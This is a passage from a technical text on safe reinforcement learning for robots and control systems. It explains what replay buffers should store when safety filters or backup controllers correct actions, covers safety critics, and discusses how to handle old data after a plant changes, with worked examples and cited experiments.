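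Storing an extra field with each transition can save some of this work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues send the plant a weighted mixture of the learner's action and a safety controller's action. If the learner proposes −8, the safety controller proposes 6 and the safety controller has a weight of 0.75, the plant receives 2.5. The buffer stores the 2.5 as the action and the 6 in the extra field. The safety controller never changes, so its optimisation problem needs solving only once for each stored state. The method then reuses the stored safety action to learn how much weight the safety controller should have in each state.

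### Different proposals with the same outcome

Under projection, every proposal from −10 to 2 results in a push of 2. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). If the buffer stores proposed actions, the critic should learn the same value for every proposal in that range, so the policy gets no indication that −2 is closer to a safe push than −8.

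A constant penalty lowers the value of all these proposals equally, so the value stays flat across them. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction makes the value rise towards the safe range. At 2 points per newton, the penalty is 20 for proposing −8 and 8 for proposing −2. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often gave better results than constant penalties or none, including in experiments on a real four-rotor drone.

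An alternative is to build the projection into the policy and train the network through it. Aliasing then directly removes part of the training signal, and in experiments by Markgraf and colleagues it did more harm than when they treated the filter as part of the plant. With a suitable extra penalty, however, the built-in projection matched or outperformed the separate filter in a range of tasks.

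Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, got their best results by subtracting α|a − ã|² from the reward, where α sets the strength of the penalty. This penalises large corrections much more heavily than small ones. They tested the method on a small Crazyflie drone, using a filter that predicts from a model whether an action would lead to a violation. A PPO policy trained without the filter followed its course poorly once the filter was added, whereas a policy trained with the filter and penalty flew more smoothly and accurately. The filter also eliminated violations during training.

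The drone experiment by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues supports penalising corrections, but it used an on-policy method, so it doesn't show which action a replay buffer should store. They say that on-policy learners must record the proposed action, while off-policy learners can record either the proposed or the corrected action. They also warn that a learner trained with a filter may come to depend on it. Their penalty reduces this dependence but does not guarantee that the final policy will propose only safe actions.

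### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four records on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hover despite disturbances. They trained five algorithms ten times each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. Two were versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. The other three, which use a replay buffer, were a deep Q-network, TD3 (a refinement of DDPG with two critics) and soft actor-critic (SAC), whose policy keeps some randomness to encourage exploration.

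None of the learners with a safety system violated a limit. On the quadrotor, the unprotected versions of continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94% to 96% even after training.

The table gives quadrotor scores when random safe actions replaced unsafe ones. Scores closer to zero are better, and the percentages show how often the safety system intervened.

| Algorithm | Proposed action | With penalty | Executed action | Both |
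|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |

Averaged over all five algorithms, the penalty worked best, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where possible. Storing executed actions reduced the average performance under replacement, but the drop came from PPO, which is on-policy. It made little difference to the learners with replay buffers. TD3 scored slightly better with executed actions, though the gap was well within the variation between test episodes. The deep Q-network scored between −0.05 and −0.07 whichever record was stored.

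With projection, storing the proposed action without a penalty worked somewhat worse than the other options, as the argument about aliasing predicts. TD3 scored −0.25 with that record and −0.21 or −0.22 with the others. The deep Q-network scored −0.09 with it and −0.05 or −0.06 with the others. SAC again scored almost the same with every record, and the safety system intervened in about half of its steps regardless of what the buffer stored.

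On the pendulum, the three learners with replay buffers scored between −0.07 and −0.10 under both replacement and projection, whichever record they trained on. Continuous PPO with projection scored −1.14 when it trained on executed actions and about −0.07 with the other records. On the quadrotor, masking gave TD3 its best score, −0.16, but continuous PPO scored only −0.43.

The tests with a backup controller are the most relevant to this section. On the quadrotor, adding a penalty to the proposed action improved TD3's score from −0.26 to −0.20 and SAC's from −0.21 to −0.17. SAC's interventions fell from 17% of steps to 4%. Krasowski and colleagues did not test the executed-action record or the combined record with the backup controller, because the learners with discrete actions could not take some of its continuous actions. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well a learner trains on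 a backup controller's own actions. All the protected learners kept their safety systems during the final tests, so their scores don't show how the policies would behave alone.

### The Simplex-enabled learning machine

The system by Cao and colleagues stores the backup controller's corrections. It follows the *Simplex* principle, in which a simple, verified controller protects the plant from a more capable but unverified one. Both controllers run in parallel, and a coordinator selects which one controls the plant.

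The coordinator summarises the cart's four state variables in a single index,

V(s) = sᵀPs,

where P is a fixed matrix derived from a physical model. An index of at most 1 defines a *safety envelope* that lies inside the limits on position and angle. The backup controller takes over when V reaches a threshold ε, which is 0.6 on the cart.

The index depends on velocity as well as position. With the cart at rest in the middle of the track, a pole leaning at 0.1 radians and swinging outward at 0.3 radians a second has an index of about 0.75, which triggers a takeover. If the pole is swinging back towards upright at that speed instead, the index is only about 0.05. The threshold is also conservative in some directions. A stationary cart with an upright pole triggers a takeover at 0.21 from the centre, although the position limit is 0.9.

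After a takeover, the backup controller stays in charge for a *dwell time* of ten steps, or a third of a second on this cart. It steers towards a state one quarter as far from the centred, upright position as the takeover state. Cao and colleagues say the dwell time returns the learner to a state with room for error and gives it enough corrected transitions to learn from. They also prove, under assumptions about the model's error, that the backup controller keeps the plant inside the envelope.

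### Subtracting the model-based part

The learner's force on the cart has two parts:

total force = learned part + model-based part.

The model-based part follows a fixed formula, so the learner trains only the learned part and the buffer stores only that. When the backup controller takes over, the correction has to be in the same terms:

stored action = backup controller's force − model-based part.

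Suppose the backup controller applies −3 when the learner's model-based part would output 4. The stored action is −3 − 4 = −7. If the learner later outputs −7 in that state, the model-based part adds 4 and the cart receives the correct force of −3. If the buffer had stored −3 instead, a learner that copied it would produce a force of −3 + 4 = 1, in the wrong direction.

Now suppose the learned part can only lie between −5 and 5, as with a network whose tanh output is scaled to that range. The learner then cannot output the correction of −7, so it cannot reproduce what the backup controller did. The closest it can get is −5, which gives a total force of −1.

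Storing −7 in the buffer keeps the record accurate, but it trains the critic on an action the policy can never take. If the critic assigns that action a high value, training may push the policy to −5, where the gradient through a tanh unit is close to zero. Clipping the stored action to −5 is worse for the critic, because it pairs −5 with the result of a total force of −3, when −5 would have produced a total force of −1.

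A wider output range for the learned part solves this problem. On the cart that Cao and colleagues describe, the motor force can reach 30 newtons in either direction and the model-based part's output can reach 25, so the learned part would need a range of −55 to 55 newtons to cover every possible correction. But a wider range gives the unverified part more influence over the plant, which the designer may want to limit. The critic could instead train on total forces, with the model-based part's output added to each proposal before the critic evaluates it. The record would then be accurate for any output range, although a narrow range would still stop the policy from copying some corrections.

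The scale of the stored action also affects the reward. On the cart, the reward is a safety term minus the square of the learned part of the action. If the buffer stores −7 in newtons, the deduction must be 49 to match. If it stores the action as a fraction of the output limit, −7 becomes −1.4 and the deduction is 1.96. The safety term is below 0.87 everywhere inside the envelope, so the deduction for a large correction can outweigh its safety benefit in the critic's estimate.

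### What the buffer shows about rejected actions

This system records the executed action, so a corrected transition does not show that the rejected action was bad. The learner gets some of that information from its own actions before the takeover, because the safety term falls as the index rises. A step that raises the index from 0.40 to 0.55 gets a safety term of at most 0.87 × 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.20, while a step that lowers it from 0.40 to 0.20 can get up to 0.15. The critic can therefore learn, without seeing a crash, that certain actions lead towards the threshold.

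Beyond the threshold, all new data comes from the backup controller, so the critic may overestimate the value of untried actions, as it did for the passive agent trained on an expert's data. Pretraining in a simulator gives the learner some information about these states, but the real plant may differ from the simulator. Storing the learner's rejected action with a penalty would add direct evidence against that action.

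### The cart and the four-legged robot

Cao and colleagues first trained a DDPG learner on a simulated cart with random disturbances and varied friction. They then moved it to a second simulation, which stood in for a real plant and had friction outside the training range.

The experiments compared the pretrained policy, continual learning without a backup controller, and the full system. The safety comparison used policies after only two, three, four and five episodes of further learning, when a learner is unlikely to have adapted fully. From three initial states, the full system stayed inside the safety envelope in every plotted run, while the pretrained policy and the unprotected learner both left it. Reward curves from five random seeds also show faster and more stable learning with the backup controller.

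The other test used a real Unitree A1 four-legged robot. It had learned to walk at 0.6 metres a second in simulation, but had to walk at 0.35 on the floor. Its limits covered body height, forward speed, and the angle and speed of turning. Cao and colleagues ran 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, or five minutes in total. The main text gives a takeover threshold of 0.65, but the appendix gives 0.6.

Plots of body height and forward speed from episodes 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 show the protected robot staying within its limits. Neither the pretrained policy nor continual learning without a backup controller kept the robot safe. Reward plots show faster, steadier improvement with the full system. In the twentieth episode, Cao and colleagues switched off the backup controller to test whether the learner could stay safe alone, and a video shows that it did.

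That final test is the most direct evidence that the learner had improved and was not simply relying on protection. But it is a demonstration on one robot and does not give a failure rate over repeated trials. Testing whether the stored corrections caused the improvement would require runs that use the same backup controller and differ only in the stored action.

### When the plant receives a different command

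The executed action can differ from the recorded one even without a safety system. *Saturation* occurs when a command exceeds what the motor can deliver. If the motor can deliver at most 30 newtons, a command of 38 has the same effect as any other command above 30, which is another form of aliasing. A fixed limit can be treated as part of the plant, like a fixed filter. But if the limit falls as the motor warms up, the same stored command can produce a different force.

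When commands take effect late, the log pairs actions with the wrong outcomes. Suppose the learner pushes right and then left, but each command reaches the motor one step late. The log then pairs the left push with the movement that the right push caused. An engineer can match commands and measurements by their timestamps, or include recent commands in the state so that the learner can account for the delay.

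Backup controllers can add delays. Cao and colleagues report that theirs usually needs 10 to 40 milliseconds to compute its settings, while one step on their cart lasts 33 milliseconds. They run the computation continuously in parallel so that a recent solution is always ready, and design the controller to account for the delay.

Lost messages can damage the record most. Suppose the backup controller sends −3 to stop the cart, but the message is lost and the motor continues with the learner's last command of 9. A log of commands will make it appear that −3 drove the cart further into danger. The critic may then learn to undervalue the action that would have helped, and the buffer may have few other records of that situation to correct the mistake.

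The log also has to include the point in the control system where the action was recorded. On the four-legged robot, the learner adjusts the desired accelerations of the body, and lower-level software converts these into motor torques. A stored acceleration can match the request even if a motor could not produce the required torque. Measuring motor current or force can reveal when the motors fall short of a command, and numbering messages can show which commands arrived.

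Deleting every doubtful transition may remove the few records made near the limit and leave gaps in sequences that the critic needs. A better log contains the learner's proposal, the command sent, the measured action and a flag showing which controller was active. For the cart, this adds three numbers to the usual ten, so a million transitions take about 52 megabytes instead of 40. An engineer can then build any of the four records from this log and compare them without running the plant again.

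## Replaying dangerous moments more often

A transition recorded near the safety limit affects the policy only when it enters a training batch. If 2% of the stored transitions lie near the limit, a uniformly sampled batch of 64 contains 1.28 of them on average, and about 27% of batches (0.98⁶⁴) contain none. A batch of 512 almost always contains some, but about 98% of the transitions used in each update still come from normal operation.

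### Two buffers and a changing mixture

Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, replay dangerous moments more often by storing them separately. Their system follows the same Simplex principle as Cao and colleagues' system. The learner controls the plant while the plant stays within a set fraction of its limits. On their cart, the limits are 1 metre and 1 radian and the fraction is 0.7, so a backup controller takes over when the position reaches 0.7 metres or the angle reaches 0.7 radians. The backup controller recalculates its control law from the state at takeover and returns control to the learner once the plant is back within that range.

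The learner's transitions go into one buffer and the backup controller's into another. On the cart, each buffer has room for 100,000. A safety indicator then determines how much of each batch comes from the second buffer:

V(s) = sᵀPs,

where sᵀ is the transpose of s, the state written as a row instead of a column. The matrix P makes the states with V below 1 the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. If each state variable has its own limit cᵢ, this works out as

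V(s) = Σ (sᵢ/cᵢ)².

Mao and colleagues give ranges of 1 metre and 3 metres a second for their cart, and 1 radian and 4.5 radians a second for its pole. With these as limits, a cart at rest in the centre whose pole leans at 0.5 radians and turns at 2.25 radians a second has V = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. V is the same whether the pole is falling or swinging back up, because squaring removes the sign of the velocity. The index of Cao and colleagues distinguishes the two cases.

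For a batch of L transitions, the number that come from the backup controller's buffer is

min(L, ⌈L × (ρ₁V(s) + ρ₂)⌉),

where s is the plant's present state, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up. With L = 5, ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 and V = 0.5, the formula gives 2.5, which rounds up to three. The other two transitions come from the learner's buffer.

The experiments used batches of 512 and very different settings on different plants.

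| V(s) | L = 5, ρ₁ = 1, ρ₂ = 0 | Cart: L = 512, ρ₁ = 10, ρ₂ = 0.1 | Rough terrain: L = 512, ρ₁ = 0.01, ρ₂ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 52 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 308 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 512 | 29 |
| 1 | 5 | 512 | 31 |

On the cart, the whole batch comes from the backup controller's buffer once V reaches 0.09. V is already that high when the cart is stationary 0.3 metres from the centre with the pole upright, long before a takeover. On rough terrain, that buffer's share of the batch stays between 5% and 6%, so the rule mixes the data in almost fixed proportions.

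### What bias this brings

The rule applies no importance weights. Weights that restored every transition's original share would cancel the extra emphasis on average, as they do in prioritised replay. Omitting them is less risky here than in prioritised replay, because the rule selects transitions by which controller acted, and the system chooses the controller before the outcome of the step. Extra replay therefore should not distort the average outcome of a given push in a given state, which is the condition de Bruin and colleagues set for omitting weights.

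The published pseudocode breaks this condition in one place. It stores a learner's transition only if the next state is still inside the learner's region, so the step that causes a takeover goes into neither buffer. If, because of random disturbances, a push near the boundary carries the cart across it half the time, the buffer will contain only the pushes that left the cart inside. The main text doesn't mention this exclusion, so the actual program may differ, but anyone who copies the method should store that step.

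The network may also overfit to a few rescues if it reuses them too heavily. Early in training, the second buffer might hold 200 transitions. A batch of 512 drawn entirely from it uses each transition about 2.6 times, so at 50 updates a second, each is used about 128 times a second.

The changing mixture also brings back some of the correlation in time that random replay removes. While the cart is away from the centre, consecutive batches contain only the backup controller's actions, so the critic has to extrapolate the values of all other actions.

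Mao and colleagues want the learner to concentrate on marginal states while the plant is in one. However, the stored rescues are just as informative when the pole is upright, and near the limit the backup controller is running the plant anyway. A simpler design would always draw the same share of each batch from the stored rescues. Ju and colleagues draw a fixed share from their stored unsafe transitions when training their fall predictor. Mao and colleagues do not compare their rule with a fixed share.

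### Tests on two robots and a cart

The real-robot test uses the same model of four-legged robot, walking speeds and 15-second episodes as the test by Cao and colleagues. Mao and colleagues switched off the backup controller in episodes 1 and 20, and a video shows the learner staying safe on its own in episode 20, after 300 seconds of learning. They then tested the full system with random disturbances to the learner's commands, combined with dropped loads of about four pounds, kicks, side pushes or a computing fault, and the robot stayed within its limits. The evidence is plots and videos of one robot, without a count of repeated trials.

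A simulated robot then learned from scratch to cross uneven, partly icy ground with obstacles. Mao and colleagues compared six controllers after 4,500 training episodes.

| Controller | Waypoints reached | Result | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with a safety-based reward | 0 | Fell | – |
| Learner with an added model-based part | 1 | Collided | – |
| Runtime assurance | 2 | Fell | – |
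| Neural Simplex | 2 | Collided | – |
| Backup controller alone | 4 | Completed | 55.5 s |
| Full system | 4 | Completed | 45.3 s |

The backup controllers in runtime assurance and neural Simplex rely on a fixed model, whereas the one designed by Mao and colleagues updates its model from the robot's current state. That controller completed the course safely without a learner, so the result does not show that learning made the robot safe. Learning made the robot 18% faster and reduced its energy use by 19%. The paper gives one result per controller and does not report the number of runs or any measure of spread, so a difference of ten seconds could partly be luck.

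The cart experiments come closer to isolating what replay contributes. One compared a learner that trained on the backup controller's transitions with a learner that trained only on its own. The first learned faster and more steadily and reached a higher reward, averaged over five random initial states. The real-robot tests lacked such a comparison. The cart comparison is the best evidence so far that storing corrections helps, although it measured reward rather than failures.

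Another cart experiment tested the sampling rule. Unusual conditions made up 10% of the learning environment, and the final test took place entirely in those conditions, with the backup controller off. From five random initial states, the learner trained with the rule was much safer than the one trained without it. The learner without the rule also had a single merged buffer, so the difference could be due to the sampling rule, separate storage, or both. Testing from five initial states also provides weaker evidence than five independent training runs would.

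After about 50 episodes on the cart, the learner rarely needed the backup controller to take over, but its second buffer then received hardly any new data.

### Choosing a cautious policy through replay

Extra replay can also change which policy the learner ranks highest. Szlak and Shamir (2021) do this deliberately in *Replay For Safety*, using Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state-action pair. At each iteration, the learner replays a stored transition with probability v and otherwise takes a real step. The replay probabilities w may change as data arrive.

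Their first theorem says that the values converge with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The replay probabilities w settle down to fixed limits.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum.
- In every state that the learner visits infinitely often, it tries every action infinitely often, while its policy becomes greedy in the limit.

The learned values generally converge to the optimal values for an altered plant, not the real one. The altered plant's outcome frequencies are a mix of the real and replayed frequencies, and they depend on the designer's choice of w.

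To make the learner cautious, Szlak and Shamir first select a state and action with probability proportional to the variance of the immediate reward. They then select one of the rewards seen there with probability proportional to e^(−βr), so that the worst rewards are replayed most often. With their setting of β = 5, a reward of −100 is e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to be replayed as a reward of 100, so in practice the learner replays only the loss.

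Suppose an action pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, for an average of 20. If this action accounts for nearly all the reward variance on the plant, almost every replay shows its loss. With v = 0.5, its average reward in the altered plant approaches

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−100) = −40.

An alternative that always gives a reward of −1 now looks better. The second theorem covers this limiting case. The policy switches to another action if the risky action's original lead is less than v × (R − r_min) plus terms for the change in later values, where R is the risky action's average reward and r_min is its worst. In the example, the threshold is 0.5 × 120 = 60, and the lead is 21 if both actions lead to equally good states.

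Szlak and Shamir tested the method on two small gridworlds for 50,000 episodes each. In the first, the shortest path to the goal ran through gambles like the one above. In the second, it ran along a cliff, and one move in ten went in a random direction. Ordinary Q-learning chose the dangerous path in both gridworlds, while the biased learner chose a longer, safer one. Two earlier methods each succeeded in only one gridworld. An algorithm that gives extra weight to bad surprises failed at the cliff, and one that plans for the worst sequence of states failed on the gambles, where the moves involved no chance. Szlak and Shamir show pictures of the final policies but do not report failure rates over repeated training runs.

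The convergence conditions require trying every action infinitely often, including the dangerous ones, which is a serious obstacle on a real plant. The method is meant to produce a safe final policy, but it does not make the learning itself safe. At four seconds an episode, 50,000 episodes on the cart would take more than 55 hours.

The scheme also depends on the variance of the *immediate* reward. A push on the cart that makes a fall certain one second later still earns its usual reward of 1, so its reward has no variance and the scheme never replays it. The formula also counts each distinct reward once, however rarely it occurred, so a single faulty sensor reading that looks like a disaster could dominate the replay of an action.

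### Critics that predict failure

Instead of altering the reward critic, a designer can train a second critic to predict failure. A *safety critic* Q_safe(s, a) estimates the discounted probability that the plant will fail after taking action a in state s. Its training target is

c + (1 − c) × γ_safe × Q_safe(s′, a′),

where c is 1 if the plant has failed and 0 otherwise. If failure is certain k steps from now, the value is γ_safe to the power k. The system rejects an action when its value exceeds a threshold ε.

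The discount γ_safe and the threshold ε determine how early the warning comes. With γ_safe = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, an inevitable failure triggers the warning five steps ahead, since 0.8⁵ = 0.33 and 0.8⁶ = 0.26. Lipton and colleagues found that five steps was too short a warning to keep the pole from falling. A larger γ_safe gives an earlier warning but also assigns high values to states that are still safe.

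Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained such a critic on an easier task where failures were tolerable, then used it to screen actions on a harder one. They trained the critic on a small buffer of recent runs, in which it was already screening the actions, rather than replaying every old failure. The critic's target uses the next action actually taken, so if an unsafe early policy followed a safe push with a bad one, replaying that run would teach the critic that the safe push was dangerous.

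In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with the safety critic and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with lava pits, the fall rate during learning was 1%. The safety theorem requires an exact critic and pretraining data that cover every state and action the learner will encounter later, and these conditions are the most likely to fail on a new plant.

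*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a recovery policy that takes over when the safety critic signals danger. It pretrained both on data that included deliberate violations, such as steering a robot into the nearest obstacle. On a simulated task of pulling a block from a group without toppling any, 363 of 20,000 pretraining transitions were violations. Performance stayed good with only 1,000 pretraining transitions, which would include about 18 violations at the same rate, but was much worse without pretraining.

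In simulation, with ten runs per method, the system's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, with three runs per method, the ratio was three times as high. In the robot experiment, 649 of the 6,000 pretraining transitions were violations.

The remaining violations had different causes in simulation and on the real robot. On the simulated block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of them, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. On the real robot, the recovery policy was in control in none of them because the critic had not detected the danger.

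A critic can miss danger because it has too little data and no means of recognising this. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained one that estimates its own uncertainty as well as the risk. For each action, the network outputs four numbers: a predicted risk and three values ν, α and β that describe the evidence. The uncertainty is

β / (ν × (α − 1)),

where ν acts like a count of supporting observations. If α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 with ν = 1 and 0.05 with ν = 10. Their limit for a real arm plugging in a USB connector was 0.45, so the first action triggers a recovery even if its predicted risk is low.

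Each version of the system learned on the arm in three separate sessions of three hours.

| Version | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 56 | 71% |
| Critic in the style of Srinivasan and colleagues, risk only | 35 | 68% |
| New critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| New critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last three versions used the same recovery policy, and most of the improvement came from acting on uncertainty. The best version still had an unsafe event every twelve minutes on average. When the experimenters added distracting objects and moved the cables, its critic detected 57% of unsafe runs, compared with 82% under familiar conditions. Shithil and Liu state that the method can't guarantee zero violations.

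### Where failures come from on a protected plant

All these critics need examples of failure to learn from, but a good backup controller prevents failures. Mao and colleagues' second buffer contains rescues but, if the backup controller works, no violations. If c is 0 in every stored transition, a safety critic that outputs 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly, however often those transitions are replayed. Such a critic would rate every action as safe, including a push that drops the pole.

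Human operators create the same gap. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes robot recordings that contain only safe runs because the operator stops before a collision, and uses a learned model of the plant to generate the missing warnings. Predicting further ahead with the model made safety worse on tasks where its predictions were poor, but not on those where they were accurate.

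Simulated failures damage no equipment, and both Ju and colleagues and Srinivasan and colleagues used them as training data. Lessons from them apply to the real plant only to the extent that the simulator reproduces the moments before a failure, when contact, friction and motor limits matter most. Demonstrated failures avoid this problem because they happen on the plant itself, but an engineer has to be able to cause them safely. That is possible when nudging a surgical robot into a soft obstacle or letting a pole fall into a net, but not when crashing an aircraft.

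Near-misses are the remaining source of dangerous examples, and a protected plant can produce them during normal operation. On the cart, an engineer could set c = 1 whenever the backup controller takes over. The safety critic then predicts takeovers instead of falls, so it warns earlier but also rejects some actions that would not have led to a fall. Shithil and Liu trained their recovery policy on near-misses from 200 runs in which a person steered the arm back to safety when it was close to failure.

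Even when the data include failures, a critic may not learn enough about the states before a failure if only the moment of failure is labeled. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes a driving simulation in which a critic trained on such labels gave values near zero to cars already dangerously close to others. Spreading the cost of each failure over the steps that led to it reduced violations, with no statistically significant loss of reward.

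### The cost of too much caution

Replaying failures more often can make a safety critic exaggerate the risk. Suppose 2% of stored examples are unsafe, but the learner draws half of every batch from them. Each unsafe example then enters training 49 times as often as a safe one. If a push really fails once in a hundred tries, the critic's estimate becomes

(49 × 0.01) / (49 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 0.33.

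A threshold of 0.3 would block this push. Dividing the odds by 49 restores the correct estimate of 1%. Ju and colleagues say that their separate store of unsafe data helps keep predictions calibrated, but their formula doesn't correct for the fixed share. This kind of sampling selects by outcome, unlike the rule of Mao and colleagues, so the output needs such a correction to be read as a probability.

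False alarms also tend to persist, because the plant never executes a rejected action and so the learner never gets evidence that it was safe. Srinivasan and colleagues saw this drawback with a simulated hand rotating a cube. The learner with the safety critic dropped the cube least often of all the methods, but it performed worse than the learner without the critic.

The threshold sets how much risk the agent will accept. In the lava task, a threshold of 0.05 made the agent take the long way round, while 0.2 let it go straight between the pits. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics with the true safe region of a simple simulated plant. The critic of Srinivasan and colleagues classified most states correctly, but only with a well-chosen threshold. The Conservative Safety Critic overestimates danger only on average, so it can still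 underestimate it in a particular state.

Even when successes and failures are stored separately, designers must still decide how a policy should learn from each. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that treating both alike when learning from recorded data can make a policy too cautious or unsafe.

In simulated tests, Oh and colleagues showed that a safety filter need not reduce performance if it is accurate. Their accurate filter checked each action by simulating what would follow. A filter that required less computation and relied on a learned value reduced violations substantially but did not eliminate them.

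## Old data after the plant has changed

A plant that runs for months rarely meets Lin's condition that the laws of the environment stay nearly constant. Replaying transitions recorded before a change preserves skills that the controller will need if the old conditions return, but it also trains the critic on dynamics the plant no longer has.

### Which part of a transition goes out of date

| What changed | Example on the cart | Stored part that is now wrong | Remedy |
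|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The learner stops making weak pushes | None | Off-policy learning |
| Reward | The engineer adds a charge for motor effort | r | Recalculate r |
| Plant | The motor loses half its strength | s′, and r if it depends on s′ | Discard, label or down-weight old data |

An engineer who knows the new reward formula can apply it to every stored transition, and can do the same with a tighter safety limit. For example, if the limit on the cart's position shrinks from 0.9 to 0.7, a program can check every stored position against the new limit.

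A changed plant is harder to handle because nobody can calculate the correct s′ without a model of the new plant. Suppose the buffer holds a transition where a 10-newton command brought a leaning pole back towards upright. If the motor then weakens and the same command produces only 5 newtons, the pole falls. Stored corrections from a backup controller go out of date in the same way, so the critic may overestimate the value of a correction that would now fail.

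### A manoeuvre on a wet floor

Suppose a walking robot has learned a manoeuvre, such as a fast turn, that earns 1 on a dry floor. On a wet floor the robot slips and gets −10. Standing still earns 0. The state does not record whether the floor is wet, so the critic has to give the manoeuvre a single value for both floors. If a share f of the training samples for this manoeuvre comes from the wet floor, the critic learns the average

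(1 − f) × 1 + f × (−10) = 1 − 11f.

With 95% old data, the average is 0.45, so the manoeuvre looks better than standing still even though every new attempt ends in a fall. The average becomes negative only when new data make up more than one eleventh (about 9.1%) of the samples.

If the buffer holds 1,000 attempts from the dry floor and has room for more, 100 falls bring the average to exactly 0. With uniform sampling, a real robot therefore has to fall more than 100 times before the critic prefers standing still.

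An engineer could instead empty the buffer when the floor gets wet. A single fall would then give the manoeuvre a value of −10. But when the floor dries, the learner has no record of its earlier successes. It avoids the manoeuvre and so never collects the data that would correct the value.

Prioritised replay can make the problem worse because it favours records with large temporal-difference errors. Once the critic has learned the value of −10 for the wet floor, a record from the wet floor has an error of 0 and a record from the dry floor has an error of 11, so the sampler favours the outdated records. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a general weakness of ranking transitions by temporal-difference error.

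### Recording the conditions

No mixture of old and new data gives the critic the right value for both floors unless its input identifies the floor. With a *context label* in the state, the critic can learn a value of 1 for the manoeuvre on a dry floor and −10 on a wet one. The old data then don't distort the wet-floor value, and they preserve the skill for when the floor dries.

A moisture sensor could supply the label. Without one, a network can estimate the conditions from recent movements. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites several methods of this kind, including one that adapts a walking policy from its recent history. On the cart, the last half-second of commands and movements would show how strongly the motor responds. However, the estimate arrives late, because a robot that detects a wet floor by slipping has to slip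 before it can adapt.

Some changes need no label because a single policy works for all of them. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) found in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* that a simulated robot could handle changes in mass or friction with one policy. They had to remove whole legs from the robot to create tasks that required different ways of moving.

### How much old data to keep

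If the learner has no label, it has to decide how far to trust old data. Suppose it wants to estimate how strongly the motor responds to a command. It has n_o old measurements and n_f fresh ones, each with noise variance σ², and the change has shifted the true response by M. If the old average gets weight β and the fresh average gets 1 − β, the expected squared error is

β²M² + β²σ²/n_o + (1 − β)²σ²/n_f.

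The weight that makes this smallest is

β = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f).

The table shows this weight for 10,000 old measurements and σ = 1.

| Shift M | Fresh measurements | Best weight on old data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 4% |

Old data are therefore most useful when the change is small and fresh data are scarce. The formula covers only one number and leaves out what happens when a neural network learns a policy, so the researchers also ran experiments.

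The experiment used DreamerV3, a method that trains a network to predict the consequences of actions, on a simulated two-legged walker. One learner replayed its full history, and another replayed only its newest 10,000 transitions, or about 20 episodes. A third used a buffer designed to preserve diverse experience. The table gives each learner's return after the change, averaged over five runs.

| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Diverse buffer |
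|---|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motors alternating between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Discarding old data helped after large permanent changes but hurt when the old conditions kept returning or when nothing changed. The diverse buffer roughly matched or beat the better of the other two after every change, but it lost 120 points on the unchanged walker.

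The size of the change mattered as much as the formula suggests. When the motors kept 60% of their strength, the learner with only recent data scored 154 points below the one with the full history. At 50%, it scored 68 points higher. In a separate set of runs at half strength, emptying the buffer once, at the moment of the change, gave a return of 425, compared with 288 for a permanent window. But under alternating conditions, emptying it once gave 312, compared with 487 for the full history.

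Discarding old data also helped less consistently than it hurt. With a different learning method, TD-MPC2, it gained just 8 points after motor damage, well within the uncertainty, but lost 123 under alternating conditions. These experiments measured return and did not count falls or other violations. A learner that discards old data may recover its average performance sooner but lose its only records of a rare danger.

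When only part of a plant has changed, it may be unnecessary to discard all the old data. If one corner of a room is wet, for example, data from the rest of the floor are still accurate. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a replay buffer that removes old samples only near newly observed ones. This let learned models adapt to local changes in the reward while staying accurate elsewhere.

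### Detecting a change

An engineer who replaces a motor knows when the plant changed. Wear and damage come without notice, so the learner has to detect them from its own data. The walker study estimated each joint's response to its motor as

K = Σ (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) × aₜ / Σ aₜ²,

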